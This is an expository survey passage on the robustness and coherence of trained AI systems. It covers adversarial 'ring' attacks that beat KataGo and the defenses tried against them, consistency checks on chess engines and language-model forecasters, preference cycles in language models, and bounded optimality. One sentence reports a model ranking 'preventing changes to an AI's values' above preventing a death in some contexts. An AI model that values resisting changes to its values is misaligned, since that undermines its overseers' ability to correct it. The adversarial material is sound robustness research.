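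Another attack doesn't use a ring. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids that. This adversary won 91% of games against KataGo with 512 visits, though it did much worse against deeper searches.

KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to the training data. By May 2024, KataGo had mostly learned to resist them. The researchers then trained an adversary that builds larger, oblong rings, and it won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

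For their second defense, they ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo partly on games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the work by the research organization FAR AI, notes that each version resisted every adversary it had already faced but not new ones. The last adversary won 42% of games against the final version at 65,536 visits. An adversary trained separately, without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defense made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply.

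The third defense used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighboring points layer by layer, and this might explain why it misjudges large rings. A transformer can connect distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play until it reached roughly the level of the best humans. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

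The table shows how well adversaries did against the networks they were trained to beat. The second column compares the adversary's total training computation with the network's.

| Network | Adversary's computation | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins with deeper search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 10% | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023, ring positions | 13% | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
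| KataGo, December 2023, ring positions | 13% | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024, ring positions | 9% | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 26% | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
| Transformer | 467% | – | 78% at 65,536 |

(The first row gives 10% instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues used a higher estimate of KataGo's training cost.)

The adversaries behind the 47% and 75% results were trained differently, so the rise doesn't mean that KataGo became easier to exploit. The transformer's result is also weaker evidence that an attack needs little computation, since its adversary used several times as much in total as the transformer did. Another design, *ResTNet* (2024), alternates convolutional and transformer layers and significantly reduces the success of ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust but still vulnerable.

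KataGo has kept improving since these tests, and its training site announced a very strong new large network in April 2026. But the site's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, which rarely produce rings, so a higher rating is weak evidence about whether the attack still works.

### Missing experience or inevitable weakness?

One explanation is that self-play almost never produces these positions, so the network never learns to evaluate them. In terms of the amortization gap, this would be a failure of generalization. Idealized forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, but in practice KataGo plays opponents much like itself. If neither side can attack a ring effectively, training does not discourage building one.

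Several results support this explanation. The adversary's network has about 1 million parameters, compared with 47 million for the KataGo network it beat, so exploiting these positions doesn't take an especially large network. The transformer learned the same weakness from self-play despite its different structure. As it trained, it became stronger at ordinary Go but more vulnerable to the original adversary. A lack of layers is also unlikely to be the main cause, because the transformer misjudged a ring even on an 11-by-11 board, where information travels a shorter distance.

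But KataGo kept losing to new kinds of ring after more than a year of training on ring positions, so missing experience can't be the whole explanation. The variations look minor to a person, and the same defense works against all of them. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule.

The other explanation is that some weakness is inevitable. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, and Wang and colleagues point out that perfect play is intractable, so any program must have weak spots. This is surely right, but an imperfect program could still lose only to opponents who play brilliantly. The explanation doesn't account for why a novice can see the losing mistake, or why finding the weakness took a tenth of the computation used to train the program.

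Tseng and colleagues therefore propose standards that don't require perfect play. One is that a person of ordinary skill who takes over at any point in the game shouldn't be able to do reliably and substantially better than the program. KataGo fails this test because an amateur could avoid the fatal mistake in virtually all of these attacks. Another standard measures the resources needed to train a successful adversary, which a defense can increase even if it can't remove every weakness.

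So far, the defenses have not reliably increased the compute needed to train a successful adversary. From early results against the May 2023 network, Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that a win rate above 90% at 4,096 visits would take 10,000 GPU-days, compared with about 1,200 for 94% against the undefended network. But Tseng and colleagues trained an existing adversary for only 293 more GPU-days, and it won 75% of games against the May 2024 network.

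They still think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, because defending against any one known attack takes little computation. Finding the attacks is the bottleneck, and took 18 times as much computation as the defense over the nine rounds. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that aim for an equilibrium, as DeepNash's does. Either might expose a weakness like the ring during training, before an opponent finds it.

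## Testing game engines and forecasters for self-contradiction

Even an amateur can see that the stones are about to die in KataGo's ring mistake. Most errors by a superhuman program are harder to spot, since nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes asking a system several logically related questions and checking whether its answers contradict each other. A forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives 40% for the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which.

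In general, a check consists of a relation $P$ between questions and a relation $Q$ that the correct answers must then satisfy. A system $f$ is consistent if, for all questions,

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots).$$

A forecaster whose probabilities contradict each other can lose money by betting on them. Suppose it treats its probabilities as fair prices for claims that pay 1 if an event happens, and it buys a claim on A for 0.60 and a claim on not-A for 0.50. Exactly one of the claims will pay, so it has spent 1.10 to receive 1.00 and loses 0.10 whatever happens. If its prices had added up to 0.90, someone could have bought both claims from it and made a certain profit of 0.10. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a forecaster is safe from Dutch books exactly when some probability distribution fits all its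 forecasts. Such forecasts are called coherent.

### Chess positions that should have equal values

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela with 400 search nodes per position, which is enough for superhuman play. Leela's evaluations run from −1 to 1, so a difference of 0.5 equals 25 percentage points of expected score. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

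| Change that should not affect the value | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

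The first row uses randomly generated positions and counts the largest difference among several rotations and reflections, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Small differences after a recommended move can be legitimate, because less of the game remains uncertain, but large ones can't. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move its estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

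Leela probably does so well on the last check because its design builds in most of the symmetry. Like AlphaZero, it receives the board from the point of view of the player to move, so a position and its color-swapped version give the network almost the same input. Nothing comparable makes it treat a rotated board like the original.

More search reduces self-contradiction, but slowly. With a single node, playing the recommended move changed the evaluation by more than 0.5 in 3.2% of positions, compared with 0.03% at 400 nodes. An eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 nodes reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the difference in evaluation.

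Random testing also misses many failures. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the positions that produce the largest inconsistencies. When Leela searched 1,600 nodes, the algorithm found inconsistencies above 0.5 in 0.2–0.5% of the positions it examined, compared with 0.05% for random sampling.

Stockfish also failed all four kinds of check. A version with a hand-written evaluation formula was mostly more consistent than one with a neural network, but it needed about 50 times as many nodes to play equally well. This advantage disappeared when both versions searched the same number of nodes, which the researchers take as slight evidence that the amount of search affects consistency more than the quality of the evaluation does.

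### Forecasts and legal judgments

Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events and write out their reasoning, then took the median forecast from several runs. They scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.2 as strong violations.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Four wordings of a question get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
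| Sports records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row looks worse partly because the researchers scored it by taking the square root of the difference between $P(A \mid B)P(B)$ and $P(B \mid A)P(A)$, so a difference of only 0.04 is enough for a strong violation. Randomness explains little of the inconsistency between different wordings. When GPT-3.5-turbo answered an identically worded question four times, only 6% of the tests produced strong violations.

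People often disagree about the right legal decision, but some combinations of decisions make no sense. In one test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided on bail for 1,560 suspects, then decided again after each suspect's criminal record was made better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail on the original record but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record.

A second legal model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed its decision only when the model had been close to undecided. Rewording the fact that the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its findings of no violation, but only 7% of its findings of a violation.

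### Measuring a clash by the guaranteed profit

Fluri and colleagues' scores use a different scale for each check, which makes them hard to compare or add up. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use betting profit as a common unit. They imagine a trader who can move the forecaster's price for an event from $p$ to $p'$. The trader receives $\log p' - \log p$ if the event happens and $\log(1-p') - \log(1-p)$ if it doesn't. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. For an event priced at $p$ and its negation priced at $q$, it equals

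$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

Prices of 0.60 and 0.50 score about 0.01 on this measure, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failing a check. Prices of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but they score about 0.057. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, where a few percentage points can separate a rare event from a nearly impossible one.

Paleka and colleagues used ten checks. Some cover negations, paraphrases and events that imply other events. Others combine two events with "and" or "or", or use conditional probabilities, as in

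$$P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B).$$

OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of questions from prediction markets and 52% of questions based on news articles. It failed the conditional check above on 41% and 66%, respectively.

Consistency can also help predict accuracy before the outcomes are known. Accuracy here means the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Across the forecasters tested, violations of the conditional check correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on news questions. The correlations for the negation check were 0.60 and −0.36, so some checks are poor predictors of accuracy. These correlations come from a small set of models, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

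Newer language models still contradict themselves. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for probabilities that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. They asked each question in a separate session and calculated the profit that bets with a total stake of 1 could guarantee. One model gave two adjacent ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167 rather than their sum, 0.7833. Betting a third of the stake on each of the two ranges and a third against the combined range guarantees a profit of about 0.011.

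The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. The consistency and accuracy rankings largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. In contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models handled mutually exclusive and nested events reliably. The results may depend on how researchers ask the questions.

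### Why separately trained answers clash

A network usually learns to answer questions by reducing a sum of separate errors,

$$\sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the label for question $x_i$. Each term compares one answer with its own label, and no term compares two answers with each other. If the network fitted every label perfectly, and the labels were consistent, its answers would be consistent too. But an amortized answer is an approximation. If the forecast for A is off by $e_A$ and the forecast for not-A by $e_{\neg A}$, then

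$$f(A) + f(\neg A) - 1 = e_A + e_{\neg A}.$$

The same parameters produce both answers, so their errors may be related, but the loss doesn't make the errors cancel. A program that calculated both answers from one stored probability distribution would always pass this check, even if the distribution were badly wrong.

The equation also shows that a consistent forecaster can be inaccurate. A forecaster that is 0.3 too high on A and 0.3 too low on not-A passes the check. One that answers 50% to every question passes this check and several others. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that assigns probability 1 to every stock rising by exactly 150%, which is coherent but absurd. Similarly, a Go program that rates a doomed ring of stones as safe could pass a test with mirrored boards by making the same mistake on both.

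One of Andrews and Sarkar's experiments supports this explanation of the clashes. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions about a stock in a single query, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. The model could therefore give coherent answers, but didn't when it answered each question alone. Chance variation wasn't the main cause, since 95% of its separate answers were identical in all five runs. Adding irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way," also increased the clashes. Each remark changes the input, and its effect on the network's answer may differ from question to question.

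### Making forecasts agree

Designers can build in some kinds of consistency exactly. For negation, they can replace $f(A)$ with

$$g(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(A) + 1 - f(\neg A)\big].$$

The prices of 0.60 and 0.50 then become 0.55 and 0.45. Similarly, averaging the values of all eight rotations and reflections of a pawnless chess position gives each of them the same value, but requires eight evaluations.

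Averaging over paraphrases is harder because they don't form a fixed set. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for its paraphrase and 0.7 for a paraphrase of that paraphrase. Averaging each forecast with the next changes the first two to 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree.

Correcting the negation clash always reduces the total squared error, but only slightly. If A happens, the total for the two forecasts falls from 0.410 to 0.405, and if it doesn't, from 0.610 to 0.605. An individual forecast can still get worse. If A happens, the original 0.60 was closer to the truth than the corrected 0.55.

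This helps explain why forcing consistency has had mixed results. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which asks GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusts the answers to remove the guaranteed profit. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. Fluri and colleagues also got mixed results when they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

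A newer method improves both consistency and accuracy by also using the reasons behind the forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 search the web and forecast each event along with several logically related ones. Its original probabilities for an event and its negation typically added up to about 0.2 more or less than 1. They then trained a smaller model to revise each forecast after reading all the related forecasts and the reasoning behind them. The loss penalized inaccurate forecasts, contradictions and large departures from the original forecasts. The table shows changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts.

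| Method | Brier score | Failures to add up to 1 | Failures of nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent set of probabilities | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without the extra training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction helped accuracy less, and one of them reduced it. Without the written reasoning, Yuan and colleagues' method improved the Brier score by only 2.7%, so most of its advantage comes from combining evidence that GPT-5.1 found while answering separate questions.

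Training can also make individual answers more coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes reduced violations on Paleka and colleagues' tests. In an audit described in *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Jev, a model built to answer structured questions, had a guaranteed betting loss of 0.081, compared with 0.141 to 0.205 for open models without special tuning.

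### Preferences that go in circles

Choices can also contradict each other. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function can represent these preferences. Such an agent might pay a small fee for each swap and end up with what it started with, but whether this makes cycles irrational is part of the debate over coherence theorems.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They repeatedly asked each model to choose between two of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

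The researchers then fitted each outcome $x$ with an average utility $\mu_x$ and a noise level $\sigma_x$, so that the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better. They also tested expected utility directly by including lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In larger models, a lottery's fitted utility came closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. But when models answered open-ended questions, even the largest named their highest-utility option only a little over 60% of the time.

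Later experiments support the trend. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices by seven recent models. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose and again found fewer cycles in more capable models, so the trend is less likely to be limited to hypothetical choices.

One objection is that forced choices can create preferences that a model wouldn't otherwise express. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the country comparison with a neutral option added, and GPT-4o chose "No preference" every time. But indifference alone doesn't explain why its forced choices systematically favored some countries. The two formats seem to produce different answers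 to nearly the same question.

Another objection is that a single noisy ranking doesn't explain the remaining inconsistencies. If a model prefers A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, ordinary noise around one ranking implies that it prefers A to C at least 70% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports significant violations of this rule in seven open models, even after controlling for the wording and order of the options. In dilemmas about a runaway car, GPT-OSS-20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

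A mixture of several rankings often predicted the models' choices better, as if a different ranking applied each time. This only partly answers Mazeika and colleagues, because their formula lets noise differ between outcomes, which permits some violations of the 70% rule, though not cycles like the one in the car dilemma. The number of rankings also varied widely, with the equivalent of about five in DeepSeek-R1 14B but only one in Gemma 4 31B in the car dilemmas.

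Changing the task can change how a language model ranks the same outcomes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. The broad order barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but on average 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another.

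Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the small Llama-3.1-8B the least, so although more capable models tend to have fewer cycles, their preferences aren't necessarily stable across tasks. In the school essay, Claude ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

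## By what standard a trained policy should be judged

Contradictory forecasts and circular preferences show that a trained system isn't maximizing expected utility, but no program on a real computer does so in a game as large as chess. It is more useful to judge a trained policy by whether another program could have done better on the same machine. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) formalizes this standard as bounded optimality.

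### The best program for a given machine

Let $M$ be a machine and $\mathcal{L}_M$ the finite set of programs it can run. Running program $l$ on $M$ produces $\text{Agent}(l,M)$, a rule for what the agent does at each moment, given everything it has observed. Let $V$ be the expected utility of following that rule in environment $E$ with utility function $U$. A bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V\big(\text{Agent}(l,M),\,E,\,U\big).$$

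If the agent may face several environments, $V$ is the average over them, weighted by their probabilities.

A perfect expected-utility maximizer would follow the best conceivable rule, even if no program could carry it out in time. A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would eventually find the best move, but Russell and Subramanian note that it might take $10^{50}$ times too long. Under tournament rules it would lose on time. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, concludes that it makes no sense to ask which action is rational for an agent that can't calculate the answer, and that one can only ask which design does best on average.

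Suppose a mail sorter can read addresses with one of three networks, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and are right 20%, 50% and 70% of the time. If the next letter always arrives after 8 seconds, the slowest network is best. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 seconds, and its arrival stops whichever network is running, the 7-second network finishes 30% of the time and sorts 21% of the letters correctly. The 5-second network finishes half the time and sorts 25% correctly. In Russell and Subramanian's simulation of a mail sorter, running a sequence of networks, quick ones first, achieved about 7% more utility than the best single network on the same hardware.

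Time limits matter in the same way for the Leela network in the ChessBench tournament. With a limit of 50 milliseconds per move, following the policy head would be the best of the three methods tested, because the other two took more than 100 milliseconds. With a limit of 120 milliseconds, full search would be best by 440 rating points.

Under this definition, the designer uses $U$ to score the program, but the program itself doesn't need to contain a utility function or compare actions. A one-pass network can therefore be bounded-optimal without maximizing anything when it runs.

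### Deciding how much to think

Another standard asks whether the agent did the right amount of computation for each decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, the agent should stop and act when no computation has a positive value. If it can run only one more computation $c$, the value is

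$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \mu'_a\big] - \max_a \mu_a - \text{cost}(c),$$

where $\mu_a$ is the current estimate for action $a$ and $\mu'_a$ is the estimate after the computation.

Suppose a quiet chess move is worth 0.60, and a sacrifice has a 30% chance of being sound. The sacrifice is worth 1 if it is sound and 0 if it isn't. Without calculating, the player should choose the quiet move. Calculating whether the sacrifice works raises the expected result to $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.72$, so calculating is worthwhile if the time it takes lowers the expected result by less than 0.12. If the sacrifice had only a 2% chance of being sound, calculating would add just 0.008. If the sacrifice could never be worth more than 0.55, learning its exact value would add nothing, because the player would choose the quiet move anyway.

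*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) shows that an agent that looks only one computation ahead can stop too early. Suppose a familiar move wins 70% of the time, and the win rate of an unfamiliar move is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One simulated win raises the estimate for the unfamiliar move from 1/2 to 2/3, which isn't enough to change the decision, so a simulation seems worthless to an agent that looks only one ahead. Two simulated wins, which have a probability of 1/3, raise the estimate to 3/4, which is 0.05 above the familiar move's win rate. Planning for two simulations therefore raises the expected win rate by $\tfrac13 \times 0.05 \approx 0.017$, before any deduction for the computation used.

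Hay and colleagues also criticize the usual selection rule in MCTS, which comes from research on slot machines. Playing a bad machine costs money, but simulating a bad move only takes time. MCTS with the borrowed rule therefore simulates moves with low estimates too rarely, and the rule doesn't specify when to stop searching. Rules based on the value of computation did better in their experiments with Go.

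Choosing the best computation also takes computation, and Russell and Subramanian note that this choice is often harder than the original decision. Bounded optimality avoids this problem by judging the whole program, including the time it spends choosing what to compute. A network can also learn in advance how to make this choice. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the value of computation as a training reward, so that a model learns when more reasoning is worth the extra computation.

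### Allowing for a faster machine

Finding the exact best program is usually hopeless, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let $V^*(l,M,n)$ be the lowest value that program $l$ achieves on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$. The program meets the worst-case version of the standard if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that

$$V^*(l,\,kM,\,n) \;\ge\; V^*(l',\,M,\,n)$$

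for every other program $l'$ and all $n > n_0$, where $kM$ is a machine $k$ times as fast. In other words, a constant increase in speed is enough to make up for any inefficiency in the program. The average-case version compares expected values instead of the lowest ones.

This standard favors programs that can use extra speed. On a faster machine, a search program examines more positions in the same time, but a one-pass network only produces the same move sooner, which doesn't improve its play if it already had enough time.

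Under the looser standard, one program can also work for any deadline. It runs the best one-second method, then the best two-second and four-second methods, doubling the time at each step, and keeps the best answer so far. If the deadline is $t$ seconds, the first method designed for at least $t$ seconds takes less than $2t$ seconds, and all the methods up to and including it take less than $4t$ seconds in total. A machine four times as fast therefore finishes them all by the deadline. A quick network followed by progressively longer searches roughly follows this design.

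### When amortizing pays

A trained policy saves computation only after more than $C/(c_s - c_n)$ decisions, where $C$ is the computation spent preparing it, $c_s$ is the computation for one search, and $c_n$ is the computation for one forward pass.

Ruoss and colleagues used 8,864 days of Stockfish time, or 766 million seconds, to label the moves in ChessBench. Stockfish takes about 1.5 seconds to choose a move by the same method. If the network's own running time is negligible, it must choose about 510 million moves, or play 13 million games of 40 moves each, to save as much time as the labelling took.

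This number is close to the 530 million positions in the dataset, because labelling a position takes about as long as choosing a move in it. A network trained on a search's answers must generally make about as many decisions as it had training examples before it saves as much computing time as the labelling took.

The real threshold is higher because this figure excludes the computation used to train the network. But several networks can share one set of labels, as they did in these experiments.

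The comparison also treats the network's moves as equal to Stockfish's, although the largest transformer was 412 rating points weaker. A fairer comparison would use a search only as strong as the network, which would take less time than Stockfish's. If that search took 0.1 seconds per move, the network, which took 0.057 seconds, would save only 0.043 seconds per move and would need about 18 billion moves to recover the time spent computing its training labels. If the search took less than 0.057 seconds, the network would never recover that time.

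Alternatively, one can put a price on the lost quality. Let $\lambda$ be the utility of saving one second of computation, and $g$ the average amortization gap per decision. Amortizing pays if

$$n\big[\lambda(c_s - c_n) - g\big] > \lambda C.$$

If the gap cancels a third of the benefit from saving time, the number of moves needed rises by half, from 510 million to about 770 million. If it cancels all of the benefit, no number of moves is enough. For a robot that must catch a falling glass, a slow search may be useless however little compute it uses, so even a policy that has a large gap and takes a lot of compute to train can be the better program.

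### Rare mistakes and opponents who look for them

A program can be boundedly optimal and still make serious mistakes, if they are rare enough. An error that loses one game in a million lowers the average result by only a millionth of a win. If correcting it would use capacity that wins more games elsewhere, the best program will still contain the error.

This is reasonable as long as the error stays rare, but an opponent can make it common. If a share $\delta$ of games contains an attack, the average result is

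$$V = (1-\delta)\,v_{\text{ordinary}} + \delta\,v_{\text{attack}}.$$

Suppose a program wins 99% of ordinary games but only 3% of games in which its opponent uses a particular attack. It wins 99% overall if the attack appears in one game in a million, and 3% if it appears in every game. KataGo was in roughly this position when it faced an adversary that had learned to build rings. The adversary had changed the environment, while KataGo's program and machine stayed the same.

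One remedy is to judge a program by its result against the worst opponent that someone could find with a budget of $B$:

$$\arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M}\;\min_{o \in O_B}\; V\big(\text{Agent}(l,M),\,o,\,U\big).$$

Here $O_B$ is the set of opponents that this budget can produce. With an unlimited budget, this amounts to minimizing exploitability. With a finite budget, we avoid penalizing a program for a weakness that nobody could find, but we have to judge how hard people will look.

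The computer scientist Sanmay Das supports bounded optimality as a goal but lists the choice of expected problems among its open questions. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge a related gap in their results on learning, which assume future situations come from the same distribution as past ones, even though an agent that learns may change the situations it meets.

### Training doesn't guarantee the best program

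A mistake isn't excusable just because a trained network made it. Russell and Subramanian point out that a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Training examines a tiny fraction of them, and Das notes that finding the best one is intractable.

For simple programs, a theorem limits how much learning can lose. Suppose the program is a sequence of decision procedures like those in the mail sorter. If each learned procedure is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of a procedure's quality is off by at most $\varepsilon_q$, then

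$$V(l_{\text{opt}}) - V(l) \le \varepsilon + 2\varepsilon_q.$$

The last term has a factor of two because the designer may overrate the chosen sequence and underrate a better one. With errors of 0.02 and 0.01, the program falls short by at most 0.04. But the theorem requires a learning method that reliably finds a nearly optimal procedure of each type, and nobody can guarantee this for a large neural network.

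Showing that a program fails the standard is easier than showing that it meets it, since one better program is enough. The network in *Chessformer* was stronger than the largest ChessBench transformer and used far less computation per move, so the transformer wasn't the best program for its machine. Similarly, a short rule about passing stopped KataGo from losing to the first adversary. Neither example shows how much room for improvement remains.

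### Choosing the excuse after the fact

Anyone who chooses the machine and the environment after seeing the results can make almost any program look optimal. A chess network that misses a sacrifice may be the best possible program for a machine that allows one forward pass through 15 layers. But if the same graphics card could have run a short search, the designer chose the one-pass limit. In the extreme case, if the machine can run only the network that training produced, that network is optimal by definition.

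*Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* (2023) argues that agents can change some of their own limits, which makes those limits part of what they are optimizing. A language model that can write a longer chain of thought can take more serial steps than a single forward pass allows, so it should be judged partly on whether it used that option well.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's limits should change the standard it is judged by. *Resource Bounded Agents*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes one view on which those limits belong in the standard, and another on which they only show that real agents can't meet it. The choice matters less for comparing programs if the evaluator fixes the machine, environment and utility function before testing. The evaluator can then report how far a program falls short of both the best known program on that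 machine and a much larger search.

### Will losses push trained systems toward coherence?

Researchers also disagree about whether pressure to improve will turn trained policies into coherent maximizers, meaning agents whose choices all fit one utility function and one set of probabilities.

According to coherence arguments, an agent that doesn't act like an expected-utility maximizer will follow some dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A might pay for each swap until it has the item it started with and less money.

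In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a system able to modify itself would find and repair such losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, points to training as another source of pressure to remove them. Reinforcement learning scores a policy by its later outcomes, so a policy that wastes money or energy going in circles gets a lower score. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three routes to greater coherence: the agent may reform itself, its designers or a selection process may make it more coherent, or coherent agents may outcompete it.

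Training pressure to remove an incoherence depends on how often it causes a loss. If someone exploits an agent's circular preferences for three cents in one training episode out of 10,000, the average loss is 0.0003 cents per episode, and training can easily stop before removing the circularity. Fixing an incoherence is also worthwhile only if it improves performance more than using the same computation elsewhere would. For example, making a chess network consistent on rotated and reflected positions without pawns takes extra evaluations that could go into search, so a bounded-optimal program may remain incoherent.

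Grace likewise doesn't claim that the pressure always eliminates violations of expected utility. Humans still commit them in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

### Does coherence predict anything?

Rohin Shah, the lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, objects in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that maximizing some utility function places no limit on behavior. For any policy $\pi$ that always picks a definite action, define the utility of a complete history $h$ as

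$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ would take},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Shah argues that any policy, even one that makes a robot twitch on the floor forever, gets the highest possible utility under some utility function. He adds that in a world without chance, the standard axioms of expected utility require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. A consistent ranking alone doesn't imply that an AI will seek power or threaten anyone.

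Grace replies that coherence can make some behavior more likely without ruling anything out. The agent's internal preferences also matter, not just whether an observer can invent a utility function for its actions. In one of her examples, an assistant buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. It now pays $6 and can't attend the classes. It might have wanted exactly that sequence of purchases. But if it wanted a good membership and more money, and weighed them differently at each step, it has a reason to change.

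Yudkowsky similarly replies that a utility function that rewards running in circles is logically possible, but that reinforcement learning on outcomes would remove it in almost any environment. Critics answer that this adds the premise that training makes the agent care about outcomes. Shah doesn't reject the premise and has since said that deep reinforcement learning makes goal-directed systems more likely than he once thought. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about what training produces.

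### Avoiding losses without a utility function

Elliott Thornley makes a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems*. He argues that no theorem shows that agents must either maximize expected utility or follow dominated strategies. The best-known result, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit a utility function, but it isn't about exploitation.

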